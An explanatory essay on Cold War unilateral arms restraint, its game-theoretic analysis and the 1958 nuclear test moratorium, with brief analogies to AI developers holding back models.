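# Unilateral Cold War restraint that the rival did not reciprocate, and what it implies for AI

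## What is unilateral restraint, and how can a rival answer it?

Unilateral restraint means holding back from a weapon, a test, a deployment or some other capability without a binding agreement that the rival do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried it from time to time during the Cold War. Between them, they stopped nuclear tests, cancelled a bomber, put off building a warhead, and promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Sometimes the other side followed, but in several of the best-known episodes it did little or nothing in return.

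The episodes bear on whether a rival would also hold back if a leading state or company slowed its work on artificial intelligence (AI) or withheld a capability that it could have built or released.

### The two blocs and their weapons

The United States led one bloc, whose core was NATO, its military alliance with Canada and much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union led the other. It kept large armies in Eastern Europe and bound its allies there in the Warsaw Pact. The United Nations' *Study on unilateral nuclear disarmament measures* (1984), written by a group of government experts, put the world's stock at about 50,000 nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held by far the largest share.

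Each side had real grounds for fear. Foreign armies had invaded Russia twice in the twentieth century. The historian Oyos points out that Soviet negotiators kept raising the number of enemies within reach: British, French and Chinese nuclear forces and American aircraft in Europe, as well as the missiles in the United States. American leaders worried about losing Western Europe, either to an attack or to a slow accommodation with Moscow, and about a surprise attack at home. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, some officials in the early 1970s feared that a few hundred accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such a strike extremely unlikely, and the Air Force, which operated the missiles, thought the danger was grossly exaggerated.

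Strategic weapons were those with the range to reach the other superpower's homeland. Their main purpose was to deter an attack by threatening unbearable damage in return. For this to work, enough weapons had to survive a first strike, which is a large part of why the United States kept three kinds. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were the fastest and most accurate and could attack the enemy's own missiles, but they sat in fixed silos that the enemy could target. Bombers were slow, which gave a president time to call them back. Submarine-based missiles were the hardest to destroy and so the surest means of retaliation. The Soviet Union also had all three kinds but relied mostly on land-based missiles.

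American battlefield nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, short-range missiles and mines, offset the Soviet bloc's advantage in troops and conventional arms in Europe. *The Reagan Defense Budget*, a 1980s paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes this point about the balance in 1962. The neutron bomb was also a battlefield weapon. Viola (2015), a doctoral study of the American decision to postpone it, describes it as a small thermonuclear device with less blast and more radiation than usual.

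The ordinary way to limit such weapons was to negotiate. American and Soviet diplomats began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and reached a first agreement, SALT I, in 1972. It capped the number of long-range missiles for five years but let both sides improve them and fit more warheads to them. SALT II followed in 1979 after almost seven years of negotiation, but the US Senate never ratified it.

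### What counts as restraint

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists speed and flexibility as the chief attractions of restraint without a treaty. A government can decide alone, act at once, and fit the measure to its own forces. Without a treaty, however, the rival has no obligation to respond, the two sides have usually not agreed on a means of verification (checking whether the other is keeping its word), and the government can resume what it stopped without anyone else's consent.

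Definitions differ on borderline cases. The United Nations experts called a measure unilateral if nobody had formally negotiated it, although it might well lead to negotiations. Bidgood and Revill include measures that are only declarations, but Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, require actions and "not just words". They also exclude reductions that modernise a force without weakening it.

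Both exclusions reflect real difficulties. A declaratory pledge is a promise about future conduct that changes no forces and that a government can easily withdraw, so it restrains much less than scrapping a weapon does. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982, when it promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A government may also practice substitution, giving up one weapon while speeding up work on another that does the same job, and a rival has little reason to reward that. But such cases still belong in the record, because the two sides often disagreed about whether the restraint was real.

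Restraint can also be conditional, meaning that a government announces it will last only as long as the rival meets a stated requirement. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear tests in March 1958, he reserved the right to resume if the Western powers did not stop as well. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he hoped that other nations would follow but did not make the decision depend on it. The difference matters for judging results, because a state that sets a condition has told its rival what it wants, while a state that sets none may have wanted nothing from its rival. Governments also hold back to save money, to quieten protest at home, or because a weapon is no good. Bunn and Holloway's definition deliberately includes military cuts that a state makes with no particular expectation of a response.

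### Four answers

Suppose country A stops building long-range bombers, with no treaty, while its rival B has forty on order. B can answer in four ways.

- It can *match*, which means answering restraint with comparable restraint that would not otherwise have happened: B cancels its forty bombers.
- It can *pocket*, which means accepting the benefit and giving nothing comparable in return: B builds the forty on the old schedule and spends less on air defence.
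- It can *exploit*, which means using the period of restraint to gain ground, openly or in secret: B raises the order to eighty, hoping to be ahead before A starts again.
- It can *dismiss*, which means treating the restraint as meaningless and so owing it no answer: B's defence minister tells reporters that A's bomber was a bad aeroplane anyway.

Cold War officials used similar language. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984) describes Soviet negotiators as "pocketing benefits to themselves" while American administrations kept changing their proposals. That complaint was about concessions in negotiations, but critics of restraint had the same worry about weapons.

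Dismissal overlaps with the other answers because it concerns how a rival interprets restraint as well as what the rival then does. A government can publicly call a gesture worthless while privately welcoming it. When President Jimmy Carter put off the neutron bomb in April 1978, the Soviet Union lost nothing by dismissing the decision through its news agency Tass, which called it mere tactics, as NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow* reported at the time.

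A rival that dismisses restraint may be partly right about the motives behind it. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration held that economic conditions had forced the cuts on him and that the cuts meant little militarily in the nuclear age, and it made no cooperative response. Bunn and Holloway agree that economics probably played a major part, but they still count the cuts as restraint because Khrushchev expected some answer from NATO when he made them. He publicly abandoned the latest round of cuts in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, after President John F. Kennedy had asked for more missiles and called up reserves. The Americans may have understood his motives and still missed whatever they could have gained by responding. A rational rival's reasons for responding depend on what each side stands to gain and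 on what restraint reveals about the state that practises it.

### What "not reciprocated" means

Whether a rival failed to reciprocate depends on what it would have done without the restraint. In the bomber example, B pockets the restraint if it builds the forty bombers it had already ordered, and exploits it if it builds forty more. An outsider who sees only new bombers leaving the factory cannot tell which B is doing without knowing its earlier plan.

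The most quoted American verdict on unilateral restraint is a remark attributed to Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense: "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." An American SALT negotiator cited it in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, recalling that the United States had stopped at about 1,000 ICBMs while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600. Those numbers are roughly right. But the Department of Defense's history traces the Soviet build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when stronger American forces compelled the Soviet Union to back down. The build-up therefore had a separate cause and began several years before the United States stopped adding missiles in 1966, so the totals alone cannot show whether American restraint made it any larger.

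It is also doubtful that the United States asked the Soviet Union to reciprocate. From 1966 to 1979, four American presidents kept the number of long-range missiles constant but fitted many of them with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. Bunn and Holloway don't count this as an attempt at reciprocal restraint, because the number of warheads that could strike the Soviet Union did not fall and, so far as they know, "no reciprocity was invited or desired". They note that Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass did count it in a 1987 book, and concluded that there was no reason to think the Soviets responded positively on offensive weapons. Bunn and Holloway's view seems stronger, since the Soviet Union can hardly have refused a request that nobody made, though its leaders could have noticed the missile numbers without an invitation.

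A rival's restraint may also go unseen. In 1968, when Moscow's missile defence system was two-thirds complete, American satellites showed that work had stopped at one new site. The pause was visible because the site was already half-built. If Soviet planners had dropped a project still on paper, satellites would not have recorded it, and the Americans would have gone on believing that they had got nothing in return.

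The opposite error is to make a match look better than it was. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and largely dismantle its shorter-range nuclear weapons. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced withdrawals that went further, covering more than 10,000 weapons. This is about as clear a match as the record contains, but some of what Gorbachev offered would probably have happened anyway. Bunn and Holloway mention that the Soviet Union was already withdrawing such weapons from its non-Russian republics when Bush spoke, and Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet estimate that the measures would save some eleven billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis.

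Whether restraint appears to have been reciprocated can also depend on when one checks. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The Reagan administration went ahead with its own programme and carried out a test in 1985, after Gorbachev had continued the Soviet halt and asked for an American one. At the end of that year, the Soviet restraint would have looked unreciprocated. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept refraining, and it maintained some version of that rule until 1995. Bidgood and Revill find that responses in the cases they studied also often came late or indirectly.

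A fair test of any episode compares what the rival did, over a reasonable period, with what it had planned to do before the restraint began. The best evidence of those plans is budgets, production schedules and minutes from before the announcement. These records are often sparse for Soviet decisions, so some conclusions have to stay provisional.

### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from seven episodes. The dates below come from the United Nations for the 1958 test halt and the 1982 pledge; Bunn and Holloway for missile numbers; Viola for the neutron bomb; and Bidgood and Revill for biological weapons, the revival of the B-1 and the later Soviet test halt.

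| Who held back | From what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, United States and Britain | Nuclear test explosions | Soviet halt announced 31 March 1958; all three stopped from 3 November 1958 to 1 September 1961 |
| United States | Adding to its number of long-range missiles | 1966 to 1979 |
| United States | Biological weapons | From 25 November 1969; a treaty banning them followed in 1972 |
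| United States | The B-1 strategic bomber | 1977 to October 1981 |
| United States | Production of the neutron bomb | From 7 April 1978; never deployed in Germany as planned |
| Soviet Union | First use of nuclear weapons (a pledge only) | 1982 until Russia dropped it in the 1990s |
| Soviet Union | Nuclear test explosions | 6 August 1985 to February 1987 |

In AI, a developer might hold off training a larger model or releasing a finished one, or a government might forbid its own forces to use AI for a particular military purpose. The rival might be another state or another company. The four answers apply with little change: a competitor could delay its own model, release it on the old schedule and take the customers, hurry to get ahead, or dismiss the restraint as a publicity stunt. The counterfactual matters here too, because a competitor that delays may be answering the first company's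 restraint, or its model may not have been ready.

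## When would a rational rival match restraint instead of exploiting it?

A country may build weapons to dominate its rival or because it fears that rival, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how fear alone can keep an arms race going. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its imports, but any navy of that size could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. No authority above states can enforce a promise between them, so each has to allow for the other breaking its word.

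A state that cannot see how threatening it looks makes the security dilemma worse. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that objected should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. On that view, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of aggressive intent. But states can compete even when they don't make this mistake. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser credits Jervis with showing that the competition has a rational basis, so states that want only security can still end up competing, and even at war.

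Governments have reasoned this way on paper. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in case Russia built one first. The army favoured building because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built, whereas if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

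### A single decision, in numbers

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a new missile before learning the other's decision. The table gives made-up values for three kinds of country. A security seeker most prefers that both hold back. An advantage seeker would rather build while its rival holds back. A committed builder would rather both build than both hold back, because it has so much at stake at home, in factories or military careers.

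| Outcome | Security seeker | Advantage seeker | Committed builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It builds while the other holds back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back while the other builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The security seeker estimates a probability *p* that the rival is sincere and will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3.

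If the country puts *p* at 0.4, building is worth 2.4 and holding back only 1.6, so it builds. A rival that is also a security seeker, with the same doubts, builds too, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 by holding back.

How much trust a country needs depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. Jervis considers the fear of this outcome the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If a country already has enough well-protected missiles that falling behind would be worth 1.5 to it instead of 0, *p* only has to be above 1/3, so the country will hold back at *p* = 0.4 without any reassurance. Americans disagreed about how bad falling behind would be when they argued over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

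A country can also make its rival more willing to hold back by making the *rival* safer. This is why some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack.

### Costly signals and cheap promises

Restraint can change a country's estimate of whether its rival is sincere. Suppose that 90% of sincere states would cancel a certain bomber, and that 20% of insincere ones would too, perhaps because they were short of money. With *p* at 0.4, 40 of every 100 possible rivals are sincere and 60 are not. Of these, 36 sincere states and 12 insincere ones cancel. A country that sees its rival cancel the bomber should therefore put the chance of sincerity at 36 in 48, or 0.75. This is above 2/3, so a security seeker will now hold back too. The cancellation is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile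 aims would be less willing to take.

A pledge that sincere and insincere states make equally often does not change the chance that a state is sincere. If half of each kind promise restraint, 20 sincere states and 30 insincere ones do so, and the chance of sincerity is still 20 in 50, or 0.4. Inaction can be more informative than a pledge. Only four of the 52 rivals that keep the bomber are sincere, so a country that looked for a cancellation and saw none should lower its estimate to about 0.08.

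These figures slightly overstate the case for restraint, because even a sincere rival may build out of fear. If one sincere rival in ten would do so, a security seeker needs to put the probability that its rival is sincere at 0.74 instead of 0.67 before matching restraint. The cancelled bomber is only just enough to raise its estimate that high.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models why hostile states would be less willing to signal restraint, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests the model. In it, security seekers and advantage seekers lose equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but only an advantage seeker also passes up a gain it wanted. A security seeker is therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk.

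In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can vary. If those stakes are trivial, an advantage seeker may cooperate to exploit its rival later. If they are vital, even a security seeker is too frightened to cooperate. At some range of stakes between these extremes, security seekers cooperate and advantage seekers don't. Kydd proved that this range exists however little the two sides trust each other at first, though with less trust the first stakes have to be smaller.

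Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that real disputes often fall within the range. Yoder and Haynes studied the question in a laboratory, where 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played Kydd's game for small sums of money. Each player knew their own preferences but only the odds that their partner was a security seeker. As Kydd had predicted, pairs of security seekers did best when the first stakes were moderate.

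These pairs still cooperated much less than the model implies. Even at the best level of stakes, only a little over 40% of them cooperated in the second round. The figure peaked at 54% when players knew that two-thirds of possible partners were security seekers. When only a third were, the pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Many players were too suspicious and kept doubting partners who had just cooperated. Yoder and Haynes concede that foreign ministers may reason better than undergraduates, but ministers also have far more to lose.

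A country's choice of weapons can also signal its aims. Jervis thought that land-based missiles revealed little about them, because the same missile could retaliate against cities or strike first at the enemy's own missiles. Submarine-based missiles were more reassuring because in 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and one side's missile submarines did not threaten the other's.

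A rival can still sometimes learn from a promise. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe a game in which some states are strongly inclined to arm, some will arm only if they are almost sure the other side will, and some in between want to do whatever the other does. The states in between care most about finding out what the rival plans, while the others mainly want to persuade it not to arm. These different aims give them reason to choose different messages, so a message can be informative even though a state can send it without giving anything up. In the simpler example above, sincere and insincere states make the pledge at the same rate, so a listener learns nothing from it.

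### Small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to build trust, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a series of varied conciliatory steps and accepts more risk only as the other side responds. President Kennedy knew the book when he made his approach to Moscow in 1963, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*.

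*Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) lists rules for a strategy of this kind. A government should announce each step in advance and publicise it widely, take only steps the rival could match, and invite a response without insisting on one. GRIT can also include some retaliation against those who take advantage, as it did when Lindskold and Collins (1978) turned it into a strategy for a laboratory game in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*.

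Small steps limit the danger, but an insincere state can easily imitate them. If 95% of sincere states and 80% of insincere ones would take a particular step, seeing it raises the estimated probability that the state is sincere only from 0.40 to 0.44. So the steps have to get bigger at some point. A series of steps can overcome very deep distrust. A country that starts with an estimate of 0.2 reaches only 0.53 after an act as informative as cancelling the bomber, but a second, equally informative act raises the estimate to 0.84.

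The first side also has to recognise the response. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), study what happens when a state tries to influence its rival's choices through its actions, without relying on diplomats. They simulated an arms race against three kinds of opponent: one that copies the last change it saw, one that ignores what the other side does, and a cautious one that answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one.

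Suppose both sides have been adding 60 missiles a year and one drops to 20. The next year the copier adds 20, the second opponent 60 and the cautious one 40. If the first side's intelligence service overestimates by half, it will report those 40 missiles as 60, and the government will conclude that its cut achieved nothing. Downs and Rocke assumed some overestimation in their simulations because they thought it historically naive to assume less, and they found that a larger bias made this kind of bargaining almost impossible.

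One solution is a gesture that the rival could not overlook. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by the American physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles and meanwhile put half of its existing forces out of action. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, put half its bombers in storage, and bury half the silos of its main land-based missile under 20 metres of earth. If the Soviet Union reciprocated within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent. The deadline limited how long the United States would be exposed.

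### A rival that wants an advantage

None of this gives an advantage seeker a reason to hold back if it decides only once. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to the state and building is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Building is better at every value of *p*. Even if the other side were certain to hold back, the state would get 4 by building and only 3 by matching. Game theorists call a contest between two such states a Prisoner's Dilemma.

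But superpowers decide more than once. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon recalls cooperation theorists' standard answer that states usually face the same issue repeatedly and can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate.

Whether the threat is strong enough depends partly on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery. Suppose both countries choose again each period, with a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each values a gain next period at 0.9 times the same gain now. Once either discovers a breach, both build forever. For an advantage seeker, permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9²) + … = 30. If it cheats, it gets 4 per period until the other side finds out and 2 per period afterwards. With a lag of *L* periods, cheating is worth 40 − 20(0.9^*L*), which is less than 30 only if 0.9^*L* is greater than 1/2.

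Restraint holds with a lag of six periods, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and cheating is worth 29.4, less than restraint is worth. With a lag of seven periods, 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, cheating is worth 30.4, and restraint fails even though nobody's aims have changed.

The longest tolerable lag depends on the payoffs and the discount factor. It falls from six periods to three if cheating brings in 5 per period instead of 4, or if the payoffs stay the same but the discount factor is 0.8. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, suggests that leaders in their last term are likely to care less about the future, so a rival might have reason to trust them less.

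For a rational rival to match restraint, one round must not change the stakes of the next, a condition that Oye describes as quite restrictive. Ordinary military budgets come close to meeting it, but a surprise attack does not. Neither would a secret lead so large that the other side could never catch up, because that side could then retaliate only by joining a race it had already lost.

Jervis recommends inspection, which gives earlier warning of cheating, and splitting one large bargain into several small ones, so that neither side can gain much by breaking any one of them. Inspection also helps security seekers, who don't want to cheat on a sincere partner but need continuing evidence that the partner is sincere.

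### Why restraint fails

Restraint can go unmatched for four separate reasons, and a historian would look for different evidence of each.

- The signal may have told the rival nothing. A security seeker that would gladly have matched builds because it sees a cheap promise, a cut forced by lack of money, or the substitution of one weapon for another. Its private papers should show officials explaining the gesture away, and a more costly act might have changed their minds.
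- The rival may have wanted an advantage. In that case its officials could accept that the restraint was genuine and still see it as an opportunity. Better signals would not have helped, though a credible threat to resume might have.
- Detection may have taken too long. An advantage seeker then has a motive to agree to restraint and cheat, while a security seeker may refuse to join because it has no means of checking. The signs are secret preparations in the first case and complaints about verification in the second.
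- The rival's programme may have been driven from within. A committed builder gets 2 per period from mutual restraint and 3 from mutual building, so the threat of an arms race does not deter it and no detection lag is short enough. Its production plans should look the same before, during and after the other side's restraint.

Oye calls the last of these situations Deadlock. He advises scholars who see a conflict to consider Deadlock first, before asking why two states failed to achieve a common interest, because they may not have had one. This advice is useful because an arms race alone doesn't show whether they did. Downs and Rocke point out that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone, and all three countries in the table have that preference.

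A single episode can involve several causes. If a government misreads a gesture that it would have exploited anyway, a clearer gesture would have made no difference. A rival's failure to reciprocate also doesn't identify the cause, since a frightened state, a greedy one and one already committed to its buildup might all carry on as planned.

### Can a state reason at all?

The models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. Real governments contain ministries, armed services and arms makers that want different things, and some of them may never consider the rival's restraint. Oye accepts much of this. He acknowledges that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation would reciprocate a rival's move, and that leaders may find it easier to win support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's behaviour.

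Domestic politics can enter the calculation through the values a state attaches to each outcome. Jervis argues that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes a state value weapons for their own sake, while urgent needs at home make an arms race more burdensome and the state more willing to relax. A state committed to building weapons is a simple example. Theorists have also dropped the assumption that governments have perfect intelligence and full control of their own agencies. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation under these more realistic conditions.

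The reply is convincing where one faction in the rival government has won the argument. It is weaker where none has, because the government may have no settled ranking of the outcomes to put in a payoff table. If its foreign ministry wants to match the restraint but its defence ministry has already signed the contracts, the government may respond late or only partly, and the other side may abandon its restraint in the meantime. Explaining such a failure requires knowing who in the rival government could have stopped the programme and what they knew at the time about the other side's restraint.

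## How did the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 begin?

The Eisenhower administration was divided over nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a moratorium, or temporary halt, would improve America's reputation. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Eisenhower telling his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot".

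Public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from an American explosion in 1954, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By January 1958 more than nine thousand scientists had signed a petition for an immediate end to testing.

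### The Soviet halt

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons. Four days later, Khrushchev told the Chinese premier that the halt would no longer bind the Soviet Union if the United States and Britain went on testing (Khrushchev, 1958, *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*).

Khrushchev could be fairly sure that the Americans and British would go on testing. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958) pointed out, the Soviet Union had just finished an extensive series of tests, and the other two had already published their plans for the spring and summer. Eisenhower replied on 8 April, in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), that the timing and wording of the Soviet halt raised questions about what it meant. He complained that the Soviet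 Union had promised in bold headlines not to test and had added in small type that it might.

The dismissal had some justification. A country that has just finished a test series needs months to study the results and prepare the next one, so it loses little by stopping then. Khrushchev made the same argument in August, when he called a one-year American pause meaningless because new tests took a year to prepare.

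In private, American officials took the Soviet interest in a test ban more seriously. Three State Department analysts wrote on 28 March that Moscow probably saw a ban as a way to keep a fourth country from getting nuclear weapons without giving up much itself. The White House had also considered a halt of its own. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of government records from that spring, includes a discussion with Eisenhower at which a proposal to suspend testing was dropped. Dulles told reporters on 1 April that the White House had considered making a statement before the Soviet one, according to a chronology in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

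A halt could also serve American military interests if it came late enough. In late March a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe estimated that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon. According to another document in the ICAAD archive, Eisenhower's science advisers wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, the big American test series planned for that summer, because it would preserve a technical lead that the country could not otherwise keep.

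### What the Geneva experts found

Eisenhower's letter also proposed that specialists from both sides study how to monitor a ban. They met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes how they reached agreement.

The experts considered four main ways to detect an explosion: sound waves in air or water, radioactive debris, seismic waves in the ground, and the burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. This network would have a good chance of identifying any explosion of one kiloton or more, except underground. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

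Underground tests were harder to identify because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. The experts thought the network could identify at least 90% of disturbances equivalent to five kilotons. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of at least this size each year, and inspectors would have to visit the site of each event to determine whether it had been a nuclear test. These estimates relied heavily on data from one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957.

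The two sides compromised on the number of monitoring posts. To monitor explosions as small as one kiloton, the Western scientists first wanted about 650 posts and the Soviet side proposed 100. When the West suggested five kilotons as the standard for underground tests, the Soviet side raised its figure to 130. Just before the talks ended, it accepted the Western figure of 160 to 170, which meant 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union. It also accepted occasional flights over Soviet territory by Soviet aircraft carrying foreign observers, and the principle of on-site inspection.

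Before the conference, many of the American delegates suspected that Moscow wanted to test in secret while the West stopped. Scoville reports that the talks changed the minds of all the Western representatives he spoke to about it. The Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network that could detect tests as small as one kiloton, while a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive one. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked being caught in a secret test. The experts' report did not settle who would staff the posts or how the control organisation would decide to send inspectors.

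### The August offer and the rush to test

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered on 22 August to start negotiating a treaty by 31 October. If the other nuclear powers accepted, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Under a treaty, it would then renew the suspension a year at a time, as long as the inspection system was working and there was satisfactory progress on other major arms control measures. Britain made a similar offer.

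The terms were a compromise reached in Washington, which *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs partly from interviews with participants. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to test until a treaty came into force. The State Department argued that public opinion required a halt during the talks. The one-year limit partly satisfied opponents of a halt, who also insisted on the link to other arms control. Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, who had recently led the commission, that the commission's approach offered only an endless arms race.

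Khrushchev replied in the newspaper *Pravda* on 29 August, and *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958) circulated the text at the United Nations. Khrushchev accepted the date for talks but rejected the conditions. He counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July and accused the West of using the Soviet halt to gain a military advantage. He said these tests had released the Soviet Union from its promise.

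Khrushchev accused the West of exploiting Soviet restraint. But the United States had announced the Hardtack series well before the Soviet halt, so it is more accurate to say that it pocketed that restraint over the summer. The Americans then added tests originally planned for later, in an effort nicknamed "Operation Deadline", but they were rushing to finish before their own halt on 31 October.

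The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, six months after stopping, and set off fourteen explosions by 25 October, seven of them in the megaton range. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, claimed that the Soviet Union had a right to continue until it had matched the number of Western tests since March. It had little hope of catching up by the end of October. According to an official American count of announced tests, the United States had carried out 66 in 1958 and the Soviet Union 23. The last American test took place shortly before midnight on 30 October.

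### A suspension without a signature

The talks opened in Geneva the next day. The United States and Britain stopped testing, but the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, announced that the Soviet tests had freed the United States from its offer. He kept the suspension in place "for the time being" anyway, but warned that he would reconsider unless the Soviet Union soon stopped. The last Soviet test had taken place four days earlier. If Eisenhower had copied the Soviet Union and resumed testing, the moratorium might have ended in its first week.

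The United States had also backed a United Nations resolution, adopted on 4 November, that urged the three powers not to test while negotiations continued. This went further than the August offer, which had promised only a one-year suspension. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission may not have objected to the difference because nobody expected the talks to last that long.

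The Geneva test-ban talks lasted until January 1962. The one-year American test suspension was due to expire in October 1959, but the United States extended it to the end of December. In August 1959, the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests*, a New Zealand Press Association report from Moscow.

On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States would be free to test once the moratorium expired two days later, but would announce any resumption in advance. The Defense Department had pressed for new tests, while Vice President Richard Nixon thought that resuming would be difficult with a summit and a presidential trip to Russia ahead. From then on, the United States refrained from testing without having promised to.

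### The argument over inspection

Eisenhower blamed the lack of a treaty on Soviet experts who, he said, followed political orders and refused to take the problem of underground tests seriously. The dispute had begun with Soviet demands for a veto over inspections and for control posts staffed mainly by the host country. In January 1959 the Americans made it worse by announcing that underground tests in Nevada the previous autumn had shown earthquakes and explosions to be harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought. Dulles feared that Moscow would see the announcement as a breach of faith.

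The American figures were wrong. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the figures, but the American work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light.

The second American worry had a sounder basis. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal so much that, in theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. The hole would have to be about a million cubic metres for a 10-kiloton bomb. Harold Brown, then a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that the Soviet scientists accepted this theory in private but denied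 it in public. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later blamed the failure to reach a treaty on the American obsession with the "big hole".

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested getting around the veto by having the two sides agree in advance on a fixed number of inspections each year. The United States and Britain wanted 20 a year, but in July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three.

The difference mattered greatly for deterrence. If five of a year's 100 suspicious events were secret tests by one state and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have about a 67% chance of visiting at least one test site in 20 visits, but only about a 14% chance in three. Good intelligence could improve the inspectors' odds, but even at the right site they might find nothing, because the radioactive debris would be deep underground.

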